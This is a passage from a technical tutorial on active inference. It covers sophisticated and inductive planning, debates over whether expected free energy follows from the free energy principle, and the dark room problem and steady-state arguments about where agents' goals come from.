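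Replanning can't help when the agent's first move is a mistake it can't undo. Suppose the preferences are again 3 and −1, and the information is counted only once. Two steps in an arm score 2.514, made up of 2 for the outcomes and 0.514 for what the rat learns from them. "Cue, then right arm" scores only 1.693, so the rat enters an arm without reading the cue, and it can't leave if the arm turns out to be the bad one.

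The second plan scores badly because it specifies an arm before the rat has read the cue. Half the time the cue will point to the other arm, and a fixed sequence of actions cannot change in response.

### Sophisticated inference

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) removes this limitation. The agent considers what it would believe after each possible observation, and what it would then do. The word "sophisticated" is borrowed from economics, where it describes someone who has beliefs about their own or another person's beliefs.

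The score becomes recursive:

G(o_t, a_t) = risk + ambiguity (next step) + E[G(o_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

The last term averages over the observations that might follow the action and over the actions the agent would choose after each one. In the maze, the rat works out that the cue will point left or right, and that either way it would go to the arm the cue indicates. That arm is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6.

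| First move | One step | Two steps, fixed plan | Two steps, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.693 | 1.693 | 3.293 |
| Arm | 1.368 | 2.514 | 2.514 |

The cue now has the highest score, 3.293, if the rat makes the best choice at the second step. If the rat instead chooses by a softmax with a precision of 1, the cue scores 2.86, which is still the highest.

Even without information gain, reading the cue first scores 2.6 and entering an arm scores 2, because the agent can use the knowledge at the second step. Friston and colleagues present a similar game as one that agents maximising expected utility fail at, on the grounds that every sequence of moves has the same expected utility. That is true of sequences fixed in advance, but not for an agent that can wait for the cue before choosing an arm. They acknowledge that some reinforcement learning methods also plan over the agent's future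 beliefs, but claim that an active inference agent differs by looking for information beyond what the task requires.

The method searches a tree that branches at every action and every observation. With four actions and three possible observations after each, the tree has 12 branches after one step and about 250,000 after five. Friston and colleagues prune it by dropping any branch whose action or observation falls below a threshold probability, such as 1/16. This greatly reduces the computation, but the agent then plans without considering what would follow a rare observation, however bad.

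The recursion resembles the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning in reinforcement learning, which defines the value of a state as its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. The basic Bellman equation works with states, whereas sophisticated inference works with beliefs about states. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) borrows more from the older method by replacing the forward search with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. Preferences about the end can then influence earlier decisions without a search through every path. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the tree by alternating the agent's own moves with those it expects from a second agent.

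### Working back from an intended state

A hard goal still gives no guidance to an agent whose search does not reach it. To address this, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) propose *inductive planning* in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*. They give the agent an *intended state*, written h, in addition to its preferences over outcomes. The preferences apply along the whole route, and h specifies only its endpoint.

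The agent begins with the intended state and finds every state from which some action could lead there. It adds these to the set, finds the states that lead to any of them, and continues until the set includes its present state. The number of rounds is the length of the shortest route. To make progress, the agent's next state has to belong to the set as it stood one round earlier. A policy that leads anywhere else incurs a large cost, H, and the choice of policy becomes

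q(π) = softmax(−G − H)

In the three-by-three grid from the last section, an agent in the top left corner intends to reach the bottom right. The set grows from one square to three, six, eight and finally all nine, including the starting corner. After its first move the agent must be in one of the eight squares, so it can't stay where it is. After the next move it must be in one of the six. The agent only needs to plan one step at a time, and the modeller doesn't have to rank the squares by hand. Where two moves lead to equally short paths, as at the start, the agent uses G to choose between them, so it can take the more informative one.

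The backward pass takes little computation because it only checks whether each transition is possible, meaning that its probability exceeds a small threshold. The agent may therefore prefer a short route that seldom works to a longer one that always does. The backward pass also requires the agent to have precise beliefs about the hidden states. In the maze with the cue, the rat cannot tell which arm to head for until it knows the context, so it has to use G to decide to visit the cue first.

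Friston and colleagues tested the idea by simulating an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish appeared to learn the video game Pong. In both the experiment and the simulation, missing the ball could be followed by random input. A simulated agent with no intended state learned that misses led to unpredictable observations. It avoided these highly ambiguous states and so came to hit the ball. It played fluently in a box of 5 by 6 units but struggled in one of 8 by 4. When the researchers made hitting the ball its intended state, it mastered the harder game in under three minutes of simulated play.

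They call the first agent's behaviour "sentient", which here means only planning based on the sensory consequences of actions, and the second's "intentional", which means only planning towards a hidden state. By their definition, a baby cannot act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states.

An intended state can also change during a task. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an animal that must visit four places in a maze in a repeating order. The upper level of the model learns the order, and the lower level handles navigation among the maze's 105 locations. Whenever the agent reaches one goal, the upper level selects the next and passes it down as an intended state. The lower level then penalizes each location in proportion to its distance from that goal. When the experimenters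 move the four places, the agent keeps the order it has learned and only has to learn their new locations.

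## Does the planning objective follow from minimising free energy?

The rat in the last section scored its policies by expected free energy, which includes a term that rewards gaining information. The modeller chose how much the rat liked food and disliked shocks, but someone also had to choose the score. If the score follows from minimising free energy, every active inference agent is curious as a matter of principle. Otherwise, theorists added the curiosity, just as the modeller added the liking for food.

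### The usual argument

The usual case for expected free energy is an argument by contradiction. An agent needs some prior belief about which policies it will follow. According to the free energy principle, everything about the agent changes to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its policies. If the agent believed it would follow policies that lead to high free energy, it would follow them, which contradicts the principle. The agent must therefore believe that it will minimise free energy in the future. Since it doesn't know its future observations, it has to average over the ones it forecasts, and researchers take this average to be the expected free energy, G.

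Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, question the last step. The argument works only if "the free energy of the future" has a definite meaning, and they find that G is not the most natural one. In their view, a proper extension of free energy must still compare the agent's belief *after* an observation with its model, and must still never be lower than the surprise the agent is supposed to minimise.

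### The free energy of the future

Variational free energy can be split into two parts:

F = D_KL[q(s)‖p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The first part, called *complexity*, measures how far the observation has moved the agent's belief from its prior. The second, including its minus sign, measures how badly the belief explains the observation. When the lizard got its hot reading and updated its belief, its free energy was 1.77 nats, of which 0.45 was complexity and 1.32 was poor fit. Moving a belief away from the prior adds complexity, so it lowers free energy only if the new belief explains the observation better.

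To extend this to a future observation, Millidge and colleagues keep the same terms, make them depend on the policy, and average over the forecast. The result is the *free energy of the future*:

FEF(π) = E_q(o,s|π)[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p_C(o,s)]

Here p_C(o,s) is the agent's model with its preferences built in. If it is written as a likelihood that reflects the preferences, p_C(o|s), times the predicted belief q(s|π), the formula becomes

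FEF(π) = (information gain) − E_q(o,s|π)[ln p_C(o|s)]

The information gain is the free energy's complexity term, averaged over observations that haven't happened yet. It has a plus sign in this objective, so an agent that minimises the objective will try to get what it prefers while learning as little as possible. In G, the information gain has a minus sign, so minimising G favours learning.

The two formulas differ in only one place. G starts from ln q(s|π), the belief before the observation, where the free energy of the future has ln q(s|o,π), the belief after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

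G(π) = FEF(π) − (information gain)

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in G is there by construction.

How strongly the free energy of the future discourages exploration depends on how the preferences enter the model. They can replace the likelihood, as above, or they can be combined with the agent's ordinary posterior, as p_C(o) q(s|o,π), which is how the last section's score uses them. For the rat with preferences of 2, 0 and −2, planning one step, the scores are:

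| | Stay | Either arm | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEF, preferences replace the likelihood | 2.354 | 2.722 | 3.047 |
| FEF, preferences combined with the posterior | 2.354 | 2.354 | 2.354 |
| Expected free energy | 2.354 | 1.986 | 1.661 |

In the first row the rat avoids the cue and stays where it is, while in the second it is indifferent. When Millidge and colleagues compare the two formulas, they use the first kind of model for the free energy of the future and the second kind for G, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. With the same model in both, the formulas always differ by exactly one information gain. Their main point still holds, because neither version of the free energy of the future gives the rat a reason to read the cue.

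G also lacks the second property. With exact inference, every option in the maze has an expected surprise of 2.354 nats under the preferences, and G for the cue is 1.661, which is lower. Minimising an upper bound on surprise at least guarantees that surprise is no higher than the bound. Minimising a quantity that lies below surprise guarantees nothing, and the more informative the policy, the wider the gap becomes. (Sufficiently poor inference can push G back above surprise, but Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare.)

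G differs from the free energy of the future by a term that rewards information whether or not the agent can use it. An agent without this term can still look for information that it can use. In the last section, a rat that planned two steps ahead and could follow the cue's advice scored 2.6 for reading the cue and 2 for entering an arm, with no credit for information as such. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration will need this kind of planning over several connected time steps, along with a model of how the agent learns.

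### An objective with a different starting point

Millidge and colleagues also propose a replacement for G, the *free energy of the expected future*. They start from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants:

FEEF(π) = D_KL[q(o,s|π)‖p_C(o,s)]

The agent now has two models, an accurate one for forecasting and a copy biased towards its preferences. This formula subtracts the same information gain as G. Unlike G, it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation has arrived, so one objective can serve both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues say one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires their objective.

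However, the new objective also differs from G by leaving out ambiguity, which Millidge and colleagues describe as a further exploratory term. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to avoid noise. When the preferences are combined with the posterior, only the risk over observations remains, and the rat's scores are 2.354 for staying and 1.661 for both the cue and an arm. Suppose someone replaces the cue with a sign that points left or right at random. The rat's forecast is the same as before, so the random sign also scores 1.661, although it teaches the rat nothing. Under G it would score 2.354. The new objective has a clearer origin than G, but in this maze it gives a useful sign and a useless one the same score. Its starting point, that an agent should match its predictions to its preferences, is also still an assumption. Millidge and colleagues do not object to using G in practice,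 and they encourage researchers to try several objectives.

### Do the published formulas share one root?

Even theorists who accept G need to decide which formula defines it. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion and colleagues call this the *unification problem* and look for a single definition from which four published forms can be derived. Two are the forms used for the rat: information gain with pragmatic value, and risk over observations with ambiguity. The third measures risk over hidden states instead of observations. The fourth combines the entropy of the predicted states with their average log probability under the preferences.

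If one starts with risk over observations plus ambiguity, all four forms are connected, because the form with information gain is equal to this quantity and the other two are upper bounds on it. But Champion and colleagues find only intuitive appeal to support this starting point, and no derivation from anything more basic. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston justifies starting with risk over states instead, by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. But this yields only the fourth form, because the two forms over observations are lower bounds on the starting quantity, and minimising a lower bound doesn't minimise the quantity above it. The curious rat's score therefore follows only from the first starting point, which lacks a justification.

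The connection between the forms also limits which preferences the agent can have, as it did with the lizard's hot readings. If no state produces observation A with probability above 0.9, no distribution over states can give A a preferred probability of 0.99.

Agents with such preferences still run, since a programmer can choose preferences over either observations or states and use the matching formula. But the proof that the two formulas are versions of the same objective fails. Every preference can be expressed as a preference over observations only if each state produces one observation with certainty and no two states produce the same one.

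In this noiseless case, the risk over states equals the risk over observations, ambiguity is zero, and all four forms agree. In their 2023 account of the free energy principle, Friston and colleagues derive expected free energy for systems like this, with almost no random fluctuations. Champion and colleagues point out that the ambiguity term is redundant for such systems. Friston and colleagues say they keep it in applications so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations. That may be a good reason to include the term, but it concerns how the agent should behave and doesn't follow from the derivation.

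### Generalised free energy

In 2019, Parr and Friston proposed *generalised free energy*, a single quantity that covers both the observations an agent has made and those it has yet to make. It treats future observations as unknowns, like hidden states, and puts the agent's preferences over them into the generative model.

Champion and colleagues object to how Parr and Friston derive it. The derivation uses the same symbol for the probability of an observation and for the preference for it. To make the steps valid, one can assume that preferences change neither the likelihood, p(o|s), nor the posterior, p(s|o). But Bayes' rule then gives

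p(o|s) p(s) / p(o) = p(o|s) p_C(s) / p_C(o)

The likelihood cancels, and p(o) and p_C(o) are fixed numbers for a given observation, so p(s) and p_C(s) are proportional. Since both add up to 1, they must be identical. The agent would then have to prefer exactly the states it already expects. For example, a lizard that expects to be overheated half the time would have to want to be overheated half the time. Champion and colleagues say more recent presentations, including the 2022 textbook, avoid this mistake.

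Koudahl, van de Laar and their colleagues later built on generalised free energy by subtracting an information term from the free energy, but only for the part of the model that concerns the future. This gives the agent the curiosity it needs, but it means using one objective for the past and another for the future.

### Epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use a single objective throughout. They leave the formula for variational free energy alone and change the model, by multiplying it by the preferences and by three further factors that they call *epistemic priors*:

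p̃(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)])

p̃(s) ∝ exp(−E_q(θ|s)[H[q(o|s,θ)]])

p̃(o,s) ∝ exp(D_KL[q(θ|o,s)‖q(θ|s)])

Here s and o are sequences of future states and observations, and θ stands for the fixed facts the agent doesn't know, such as which arm of the maze is good. The first prior favours policies that could lead to many different states. The second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations from which the agent would learn about θ.

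Free energy subtracts the logarithm of every factor in the model. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so each prior adds its own exponent to the objective with a minus sign. The first supplies the entropy part of risk, the second supplies ambiguity and the third supplies novelty. Nuijten and colleagues prove that the free energy of the enlarged model is

F = E_q(π)[G(π)] + complexity + constant

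where complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from its ordinary model. An agent that minimises this free energy therefore trades a low G against the cost of departing from that model.

### Optimistic inference

Planning by inference has another problem, even for agents that don't seek information. In *control as inference*, an agent treats success as an event it has observed and infers which actions would explain it, but it can also explain the success by good luck.

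Suppose a lizard can leap across a gap to a better rock, with a 10 per cent chance of landing safely. Its preferences are 5 for landing, −5 for falling and 0 for staying put. On average the leap is worth −4, so the lizard should stay. But if it minimises free energy over its beliefs about outcomes as well as its actions, it can believe that it will land. Landing adds 5 nats of preference to the leap's score, and the belief's departure from the model subtracts ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The leap then scores about 2.7, so the lizard jumps. In the literature, this is called *optimistic inference*.

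Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction to the free energy in their 2024 paper "What Type of Inference is Planning?". They start from the fact that an agent can choose its actions but not the outcomes of chance. Their *planning correction* adds the entropy of the agent's action in each state, H[q(a_t|s_{t−1})], to the free energy. Ordinary free energy is lower when the agent is undecided between actions, and the added term cancels this effect. If the forecasts also follow the model's probabilities, and all actions are equally probable beforehand, only the expected log preference remains, so the leap scores −4 again.

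### Three tests

Nuijten and colleagues compared three objectives that use the same kind of inference. The first had only the preferences, the second added the planning correction, and the third had the epistemic priors but not that correction. They also ran sophisticated inference and the standard method, which computes G for fixed sequences of actions.

They used three environments. The first is a T-maze with a cue. The second, the Reactivity Maze, has a safe outcome worth 0.33 and a goal worth 1, but the agent loses 1 if it guesses the wrong goal. A cue reveals the goal and then drops the agent at a random position, so the right next move depends on where it lands. In the third, DoorKey, the agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. It must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in two rooms that together measure 6 by 6. They ran 200 episodes in each of the first two environments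 and 100 in the third. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| With planning correction | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| With epistemic priors | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 | 94 | could not run |
| G for fixed sequences | 100 | 61 | could not run |

The agents without an information term never visited the cue in either of the first two environments. They guessed in the T-maze, and in the Reactivity Maze the agent with only preferences took the safe outcome every time. The standard method visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes in the Reactivity Maze, because a fixed sequence of actions can't adapt to where the agent lands. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) use this maze to separate an interest in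 information from the ability to let later actions depend on the states the agent reaches, and find that an agent needs both.

The results confirm that the priors produce the behaviour they were designed to produce. Nuijten and colleagues also call them necessary for reliable information-seeking, but their comparison doesn't support that. The agents without the priors evaluate plans in which later actions can depend on their location but not on what they learn from the cue, so they can't recognise that the cue would be useful. The rat that planned over its own future beliefs had no such limit, and it read the cue only to get food.

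In DoorKey, the epistemic priors brought no benefit over the planning correction. Both agents succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, but the one with the correction took fewer steps, 27 on average against 31. The agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it has no separate cue to seek out. With preferences alone, the agent succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes. Nuijten and colleagues take this as proof that the planning correction is necessary in this environment, although the agent with epistemic priors reached 89 per cent without it. The more useful finding, a practical one, is that the new method can handle DoorKey because it breaks the problem into time steps. The two older methods, in the software Nuijten and colleagues used, have to list every state and observation, and DoorKey has too many.

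### A derivation or a relocated assumption?

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, show more openly what the epistemic priors do. They rewrite the priors as entropy terms added to the free energy, and argue that proper planning with expected free energy needs the planning correction as well:

| Objective | Added to the free energy at each step |
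|---|---|
| Inference with preferences | nothing |
| Planning for expected reward | H[a_t given s_{t−1}] |
| Planning with expected free energy | H[a_t given s_{t−1}] + 2H[o_t given s_t, θ] − H[s_t given s_{t−1}, a_t] − H[o_t given s_t] |

In the paper's three grid worlds, the full objective did better than versions without either the planning correction or the epistemic terms. The paper argues that only the choice of these added terms is specific to active inference. An agent that minimises free energy without them performs ordinary inference, and neither seeks information nor plans well.

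A derivation of G would need premises that someone could accept without already wanting the agent to seek information. The epistemic priors don't meet this standard, because each is the exponential of the term it is meant to produce. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries say they constructed the priors so that G would appear.

The same method could produce an agent that avoids information instead of seeking it. For the rat with preferences of 2, 0 and −2, every option has the same pragmatic value. If its prior over policies is proportional to the exponential of information gain, minimising free energy makes it read the cue with probability 0.34 and stay put with probability 0.17, as in the last section at a precision of 1. If the prior uses the negative of information gain, those probabilities become 0.17 and 0.35. Both rats minimise free energy perfectly and differ only in their priors, so the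 principle can't determine which of them is right.

Unlike a preference distribution, the epistemic priors also depend on the agent's own forecasts and change as it revises them, so the agent has to find beliefs and priors that fit each other. (In all three tests, the optimisation settled reliably.)

Epistemic priors therefore move the assumption from the objective to the model. This lets engineers apply general-purpose inference methods to planning, and it shows that curiosity is compatible with minimising free energy. But the usual argument was supposed to show that an agent that minimises free energy must be curious, and no derivation so far shows this without assuming it or restricting the agent to a world almost free of noise. Anyone who wants to defend G as an account of animal behaviour will need evidence that animals seek information in the way G predicts.

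## Do an agent's goals follow from the free energy principle?

In the models so far, the modeller chose the agent's goals and usually how curious it was. Some proponents of the free energy principle argue that the goals of real organisms follow from the principle itself. They say that anything that persists must avoid surprise, and that an animal's goals are the conditions in which animals of its kind persist. On this view, a lizard prefers a moderate body temperature because lizards usually have one. If they are right, the principle explains why agents have the goals they do, in addition to giving modellers a way to write those goals down. The best-known objection is the dark room problem.

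### The dark room

An agent that only avoids surprise could seemingly succeed by finding a dark, silent room where nothing changes and staying there. Animals don't generally do this, and people soon find such rooms unbearable. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a written conversation with Thornton as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher.

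Friston answers by distinguishing the entropy of sensations, which measures how varied they are, from their average surprise under the agent's model. A dark room minimises entropy, but the free energy principle concerns average surprise. Suppose a surface animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.04 and each of three ordinary sights 0.32, while a cave animal's model gives darkness 0.97 and each of the three sights 0.01. Outside the room, the three sights occur equally often.

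| Nats | In the dark room | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sensations | 0 | 1.10 |
| Average surprise, surface animal | 3.22 | 1.14 |
| Average surprise, cave animal | 0.03 | 4.61 |

An animal adapted to the surface should leave the dark room, and one adapted to caves should stay. Friston points out that some species have evolved to live in caves.

This removes the paradox, but the solution depends entirely on the figure of 0.04, which must also hold despite contrary evidence. If the surface animal learned in the ordinary way, a month in the dark would teach it to expect darkness, and its surprise would fall towards zero.

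Thornton presents this as a dilemma. If an agent may have any model, the claim that it reduces surprise is true by definition. If it has no substantial model and just tracks how often each sensation occurs, the claim has content, but the agent should head for the nearest dark room. Friston accepts that the claim is a tautology and says this is deliberate. Agents that live in dark rooms can exist only if such a life is possible, and he thinks natural selection is circular in the same harmless way, since an animal is here because it is fit and is fit because it is here. He adds that free energy explains how creatures avoid surprise, since an agent that minimises this bound on surprise has to perceive. Clark is more sympathetic to the principle than Thornton, but he also worries that it accommodates too much.

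### Priors for any behaviour

The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the dispute in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They criticise predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference and holds that the mind's central aim is to minimise prediction error.

The obvious reply is that a person in a dark room would get hungry and leave, but a theory based only on prediction error must explain why hunger makes the person get up. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein observed that someone lying there could forecast its whole course, up to their own death, without any prediction error.

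Friston answers that people also make predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". Sun and Firestone agree that this gets the person out of the room, but they worry that it does so too easily. They compare it with an exchange between the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Chomsky replied that people talk to themselves and make music alone, with nobody to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or empty, because "self-reinforcement" could explain any behaviour.

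Sun and Firestone think "self-prediction" faces the same dilemma. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. It isn't obvious that people make such predictions, and if the theorist can always assume that they do, no behaviour could count against the theory.

Sun and Firestone, borrowing from Klein, argue against the idea that the predictions are innate and that evidence can't revise them. People seem able to revise the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty", because they stop drinking when they learn that the water is unsafe, when they fast for religious reasons or when they go on hunger strike. Adding each exception to the prediction would save it, but nobody is born knowing about fasts, and a long enough list of exceptions only describes what people do.

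The charge of triviality is strongest against the principle in general, because a particular model can be wrong. As an earlier section showed, an agent with separate preferences for each time step can't want to eat exactly once in two steps, so an animal that wants this refutes the model. But the modeller can then add a hidden state for hunger, which the principle allows.

### Optimism and curiosity

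Two groups of proponents replied in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), hold that a working agent must be optimistic. Its model keeps predicting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, and this prediction drives it to forage. Whether a mismatch changes the belief or the world depends on precision, as it did for the mammal with a set point of 37 °C. Predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from other people. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that in a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than those about the body. A goal can also turn into an ordinary belief. For example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths and finds that she isn't may revise the prediction.

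This deals with Klein's examples if researchers can measure precision separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, saying that the hunger striker's ideology had more precision just means that the striker didn't eat. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite some evidence of the right kind from experiments on placebo pain relief, in which the effect varied when experimenters manipulated how confidently people expected relief.

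They also argue that explanations based on desire are open to the same charge of circularity, since "we give to charity because we want to" explains no more than "because we predict that we will". They call their own account highly testable because, once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations about the states it should inhabit, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. That may be so, but those initial expectations are the organism's basic goals. The researcher would first have to find out independently what those goals were, and could then test whether the organism pursues and revises them as the theory predicts.

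In a rejoinder, Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent whose optimism concerned only its bodily states should be happy there for life. If the optimism extends to hikes and evenings with friends, it depends on what the person likes. An optimistic ascetic expects a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that the word "optimistic" brings back the desires that the theory had promised to replace. They also note that people often predict things they hope to prevent, such as drinking too much on a night out. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects the equation of wanting with expecting altogether, which is a separate dispute.)

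Some sympathetic theorists also dislike the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* argues that an agent whose model favoured dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" when it sat in one. The paper prefers Friston's original answer, that a model may or may not specify dark rooms as characteristic of the agent.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that curiosity would lead an agent to leave the dark room. An agent that minimises prediction error over a long period should learn about its surroundings now so that it can predict them better later, even if this increases its errors for a while. They formalise this with expected free energy, and write that its information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics. But three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the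 information term is there because of how expected free energy is defined.

Even if one grants the curiosity term, it stops driving exploration once the agent has nothing left to learn. The simulated rat in an earlier section stopped exploring the risky arm once it knew the odds. Similarly, an agent that knows both the room and the world outside gains no information by leaving, so only its preferences can keep it out of the room. Sun and Firestone give the examples of people replaying a favourite song and a terminally ill patient finally taking a trip, neither of which will do much to improve prediction. They also object that Seth and colleagues never specify whether "long-term" means a day, a lifetime or the history of a species.

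### The argument from persistence

*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of concerns, one of which is whether the theory can specify the niche that an organism acts to occupy. The most ambitious attempt to do so starts from physics and has five steps:

1. A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states.
2. Over time, the probability of finding it in those states is high. Physicists call this long-run distribution the *steady-state density*.
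3. Surprise is the negative logarithm of probability, so it is low in those states.
4. The thing keeps returning to states of low surprise, so it behaves as if it were minimising surprise.
5. The states to which it returns are the ones it prefers, so the steady-state density is its preference distribution.

A one-dimensional example shows how the mathematics works. Suppose that an animal's temperature, T, drifts towards 37 °C and random noise disturbs it:

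dT/dt = −k(T − 37) + noise

Here k is the strength of the pull towards 37, and the noise has variance 2Γ. The temperature settles into a bell curve with mean 37 and variance Γ/k. Its surprise is therefore

−ln p(T) = k(T − 37)²/2Γ + constant

The slope of this curve at T is k(T − 37)/Γ. Multiplying it by −Γ gives −k(T − 37), which is the drift in the first equation. So, on average, the temperature moves down the slope of its surprise.

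Friston and colleagues derive the general version in their simplified account of the principle. In more than one dimension, the system can also circulate along lines of equal surprise, so it need not settle at a single point.

This part of the argument is sound, but we computed the surprise from the equation of motion, so the motion was bound to follow it. If we replace 37 with 41, the animal minimises surprise just as well at 41. The same equation also describes a cup of coffee drifting towards room temperature. The mathematics relates the direction a system drifts to where it is usually found, but doesn't determine where that is.

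The claim that a persisting thing returns to a *limited* set of states needs its own support. Friston and colleagues note that at this stage their formalism applies equally to systems that spread over many states. They later narrow it to low-entropy systems to describe living things. Which states are probable also depends on the period the observer chooses, since the density only has to stay constant over that period. For a lizard, "alive" is a highly probable state only if the observer picks a period in which the lizard is living, such as an afternoon, because over two centuries the matter that made it up is nearly always something else.

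The last step turns a statement about frequency into one about value. Friston and colleagues say that minimising the surprise of a state corresponds to maximising its value, and justify this by noting that highly probable states are "by definition, characteristic of the particle in question". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise uses "preferred" and "characteristic" interchangeably. But a state can be characteristic of an animal without being good for it or attractive to it.

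### Frequent and wanted

Suppose a woman with untreated diabetes asks for insulin because her blood glucose is too high 90 per cent of the time. The surprise of a high level is 0.11 nats, and that of a healthy level is 2.30. If we inferred her preferences from these frequencies, we would conclude that she prefers high glucose by 2.2 nats and should refuse the insulin.

A defender can say that we used the wrong frequencies, and that the relevant ones might come from healthy people or from the species as a whole. An inborn preference for healthy glucose levels, as Da Costa and colleagues suppose, gives the right answer for the woman. But choosing healthy people as the comparison requires already knowing which condition is good for her. Frequencies across the whole species don't always give the right answer either. Nearly everyone has trouble focusing on close objects by the age of 60, yet people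 of that age still buy reading glasses.

The Pacific salmon poses the opposite problem, because it puts great effort into reaching a rare state. It feeds at sea for years, then swims up a river, spawns and dies. If it lives for four years and spawns for a week, spawning takes up about 0.5 per cent of its life and has a surprise of 5.3 nats. Feeding at sea is far more frequent, so a salmon whose preferences matched these frequencies would stay in the ocean.

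A better reply for the defender is that the theory can also assign probabilities to whole paths through life instead of single states. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) explains that surprise then measures how far a path deviates from the expected one. A salmon that never left the sea would deviate from the path adult salmon usually take.

But most salmon never become adults. A female lays thousands of eggs, and in a stable population, two of them on average survive to spawn. The most probable path for an egg ends early, with being eaten. To make spawning part of the expected path, the modeller has to leave out the salmon that failed, using a standard of failure that comes from biology rather than from the probabilities.

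In both examples, the modeller has to adjust the frequencies until they match what the animal needs or pursues. The discrete models avoid this problem by using a separate preference distribution, but the preferences no longer come from how often the agent occupies its states.

### Trouble earlier in the derivation

Critics have also questioned whether the physics justifies talk of beliefs. When the lizard in the first section updated its belief, it reduced the divergence from the true posterior. In the physical derivation, Friston and colleagues *define* the belief encoded by the internal states to be the true posterior, so the divergence is zero from the outset and there is nothing for inference to reduce. They themselves ask whether the language of inference is just "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the system's most likely paths are also those of a Bayesian filter, a standard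 engineering method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy signals.

Earlier versions had more serious problems. In 2021, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published counterexamples to the original lemma connecting a system's motion to free energy. They also showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of the boundary between a system and its surroundings. They didn't claim to have ruled out the general idea.

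Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the assumptions on simple linear systems. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) summarises their result as showing that the assumptions apply only to systems whose interactions with their environment are symmetrical. This is awkward for a theory of agents, because an agent is supposed to regulate its interactions with its environment in a way that the environment does not. Aguilera and colleagues also found that the derivation treats the motion of the average state as equal to the average motion, which does not hold in general, even for linear systems.

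Some proponents of the principle also treat the agent and environment symmetrically. Friston and colleagues say that one could swap the labels "internal" and "external" and tell the same story about the environment tracking the agent. Ramstead and colleagues go further and call the environment an agent that models the thing inside it. If high probability amounted to preference, then by this symmetry a hillside would have preferences about the lizards living on it. One can accept that as a figure of speech, but preference in that sense doesn't explain why a lizard moves into the shade.

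Better mathematics might answer the technical objections, but it would not answer the objections based on the diabetic and the salmon. Those would remain even if the steady-state density exists, because they concern what we can infer from it about goals.

### Living things that change

Several critics, whom Kiverstein and colleagues discuss, also object on biological grounds that organisms have histories, unlike systems at a steady state. Nothing in a steady state records how the system returned to it. The salmon hatches, migrates, spawns and dies, and never returns to being an egg. Similarly, a caterpillar that returned to its characteristic states would never become a moth. Besides metamorphosis, the critics' examples include the development of embryos, symbiosis and the learning of skills.

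The philosopher Kathryn Nave makes a related criticism in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Unlike a stone, which persists by staying as it is, a living body is unstable and lasts only because it keeps rebuilding itself from material that passes through it. She argues that the free energy principle describes stability, and so misses the feature that gives organisms a purpose.

Kiverstein and colleagues want to keep the principle. They separate "mere" active inference, which covers even pendulums swinging in sync, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects actions by their expected free energy. They suggest that adaptive systems may keep forming and abandoning temporary patterns without settling into any of them, which would allow for history. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built formal models that show this.

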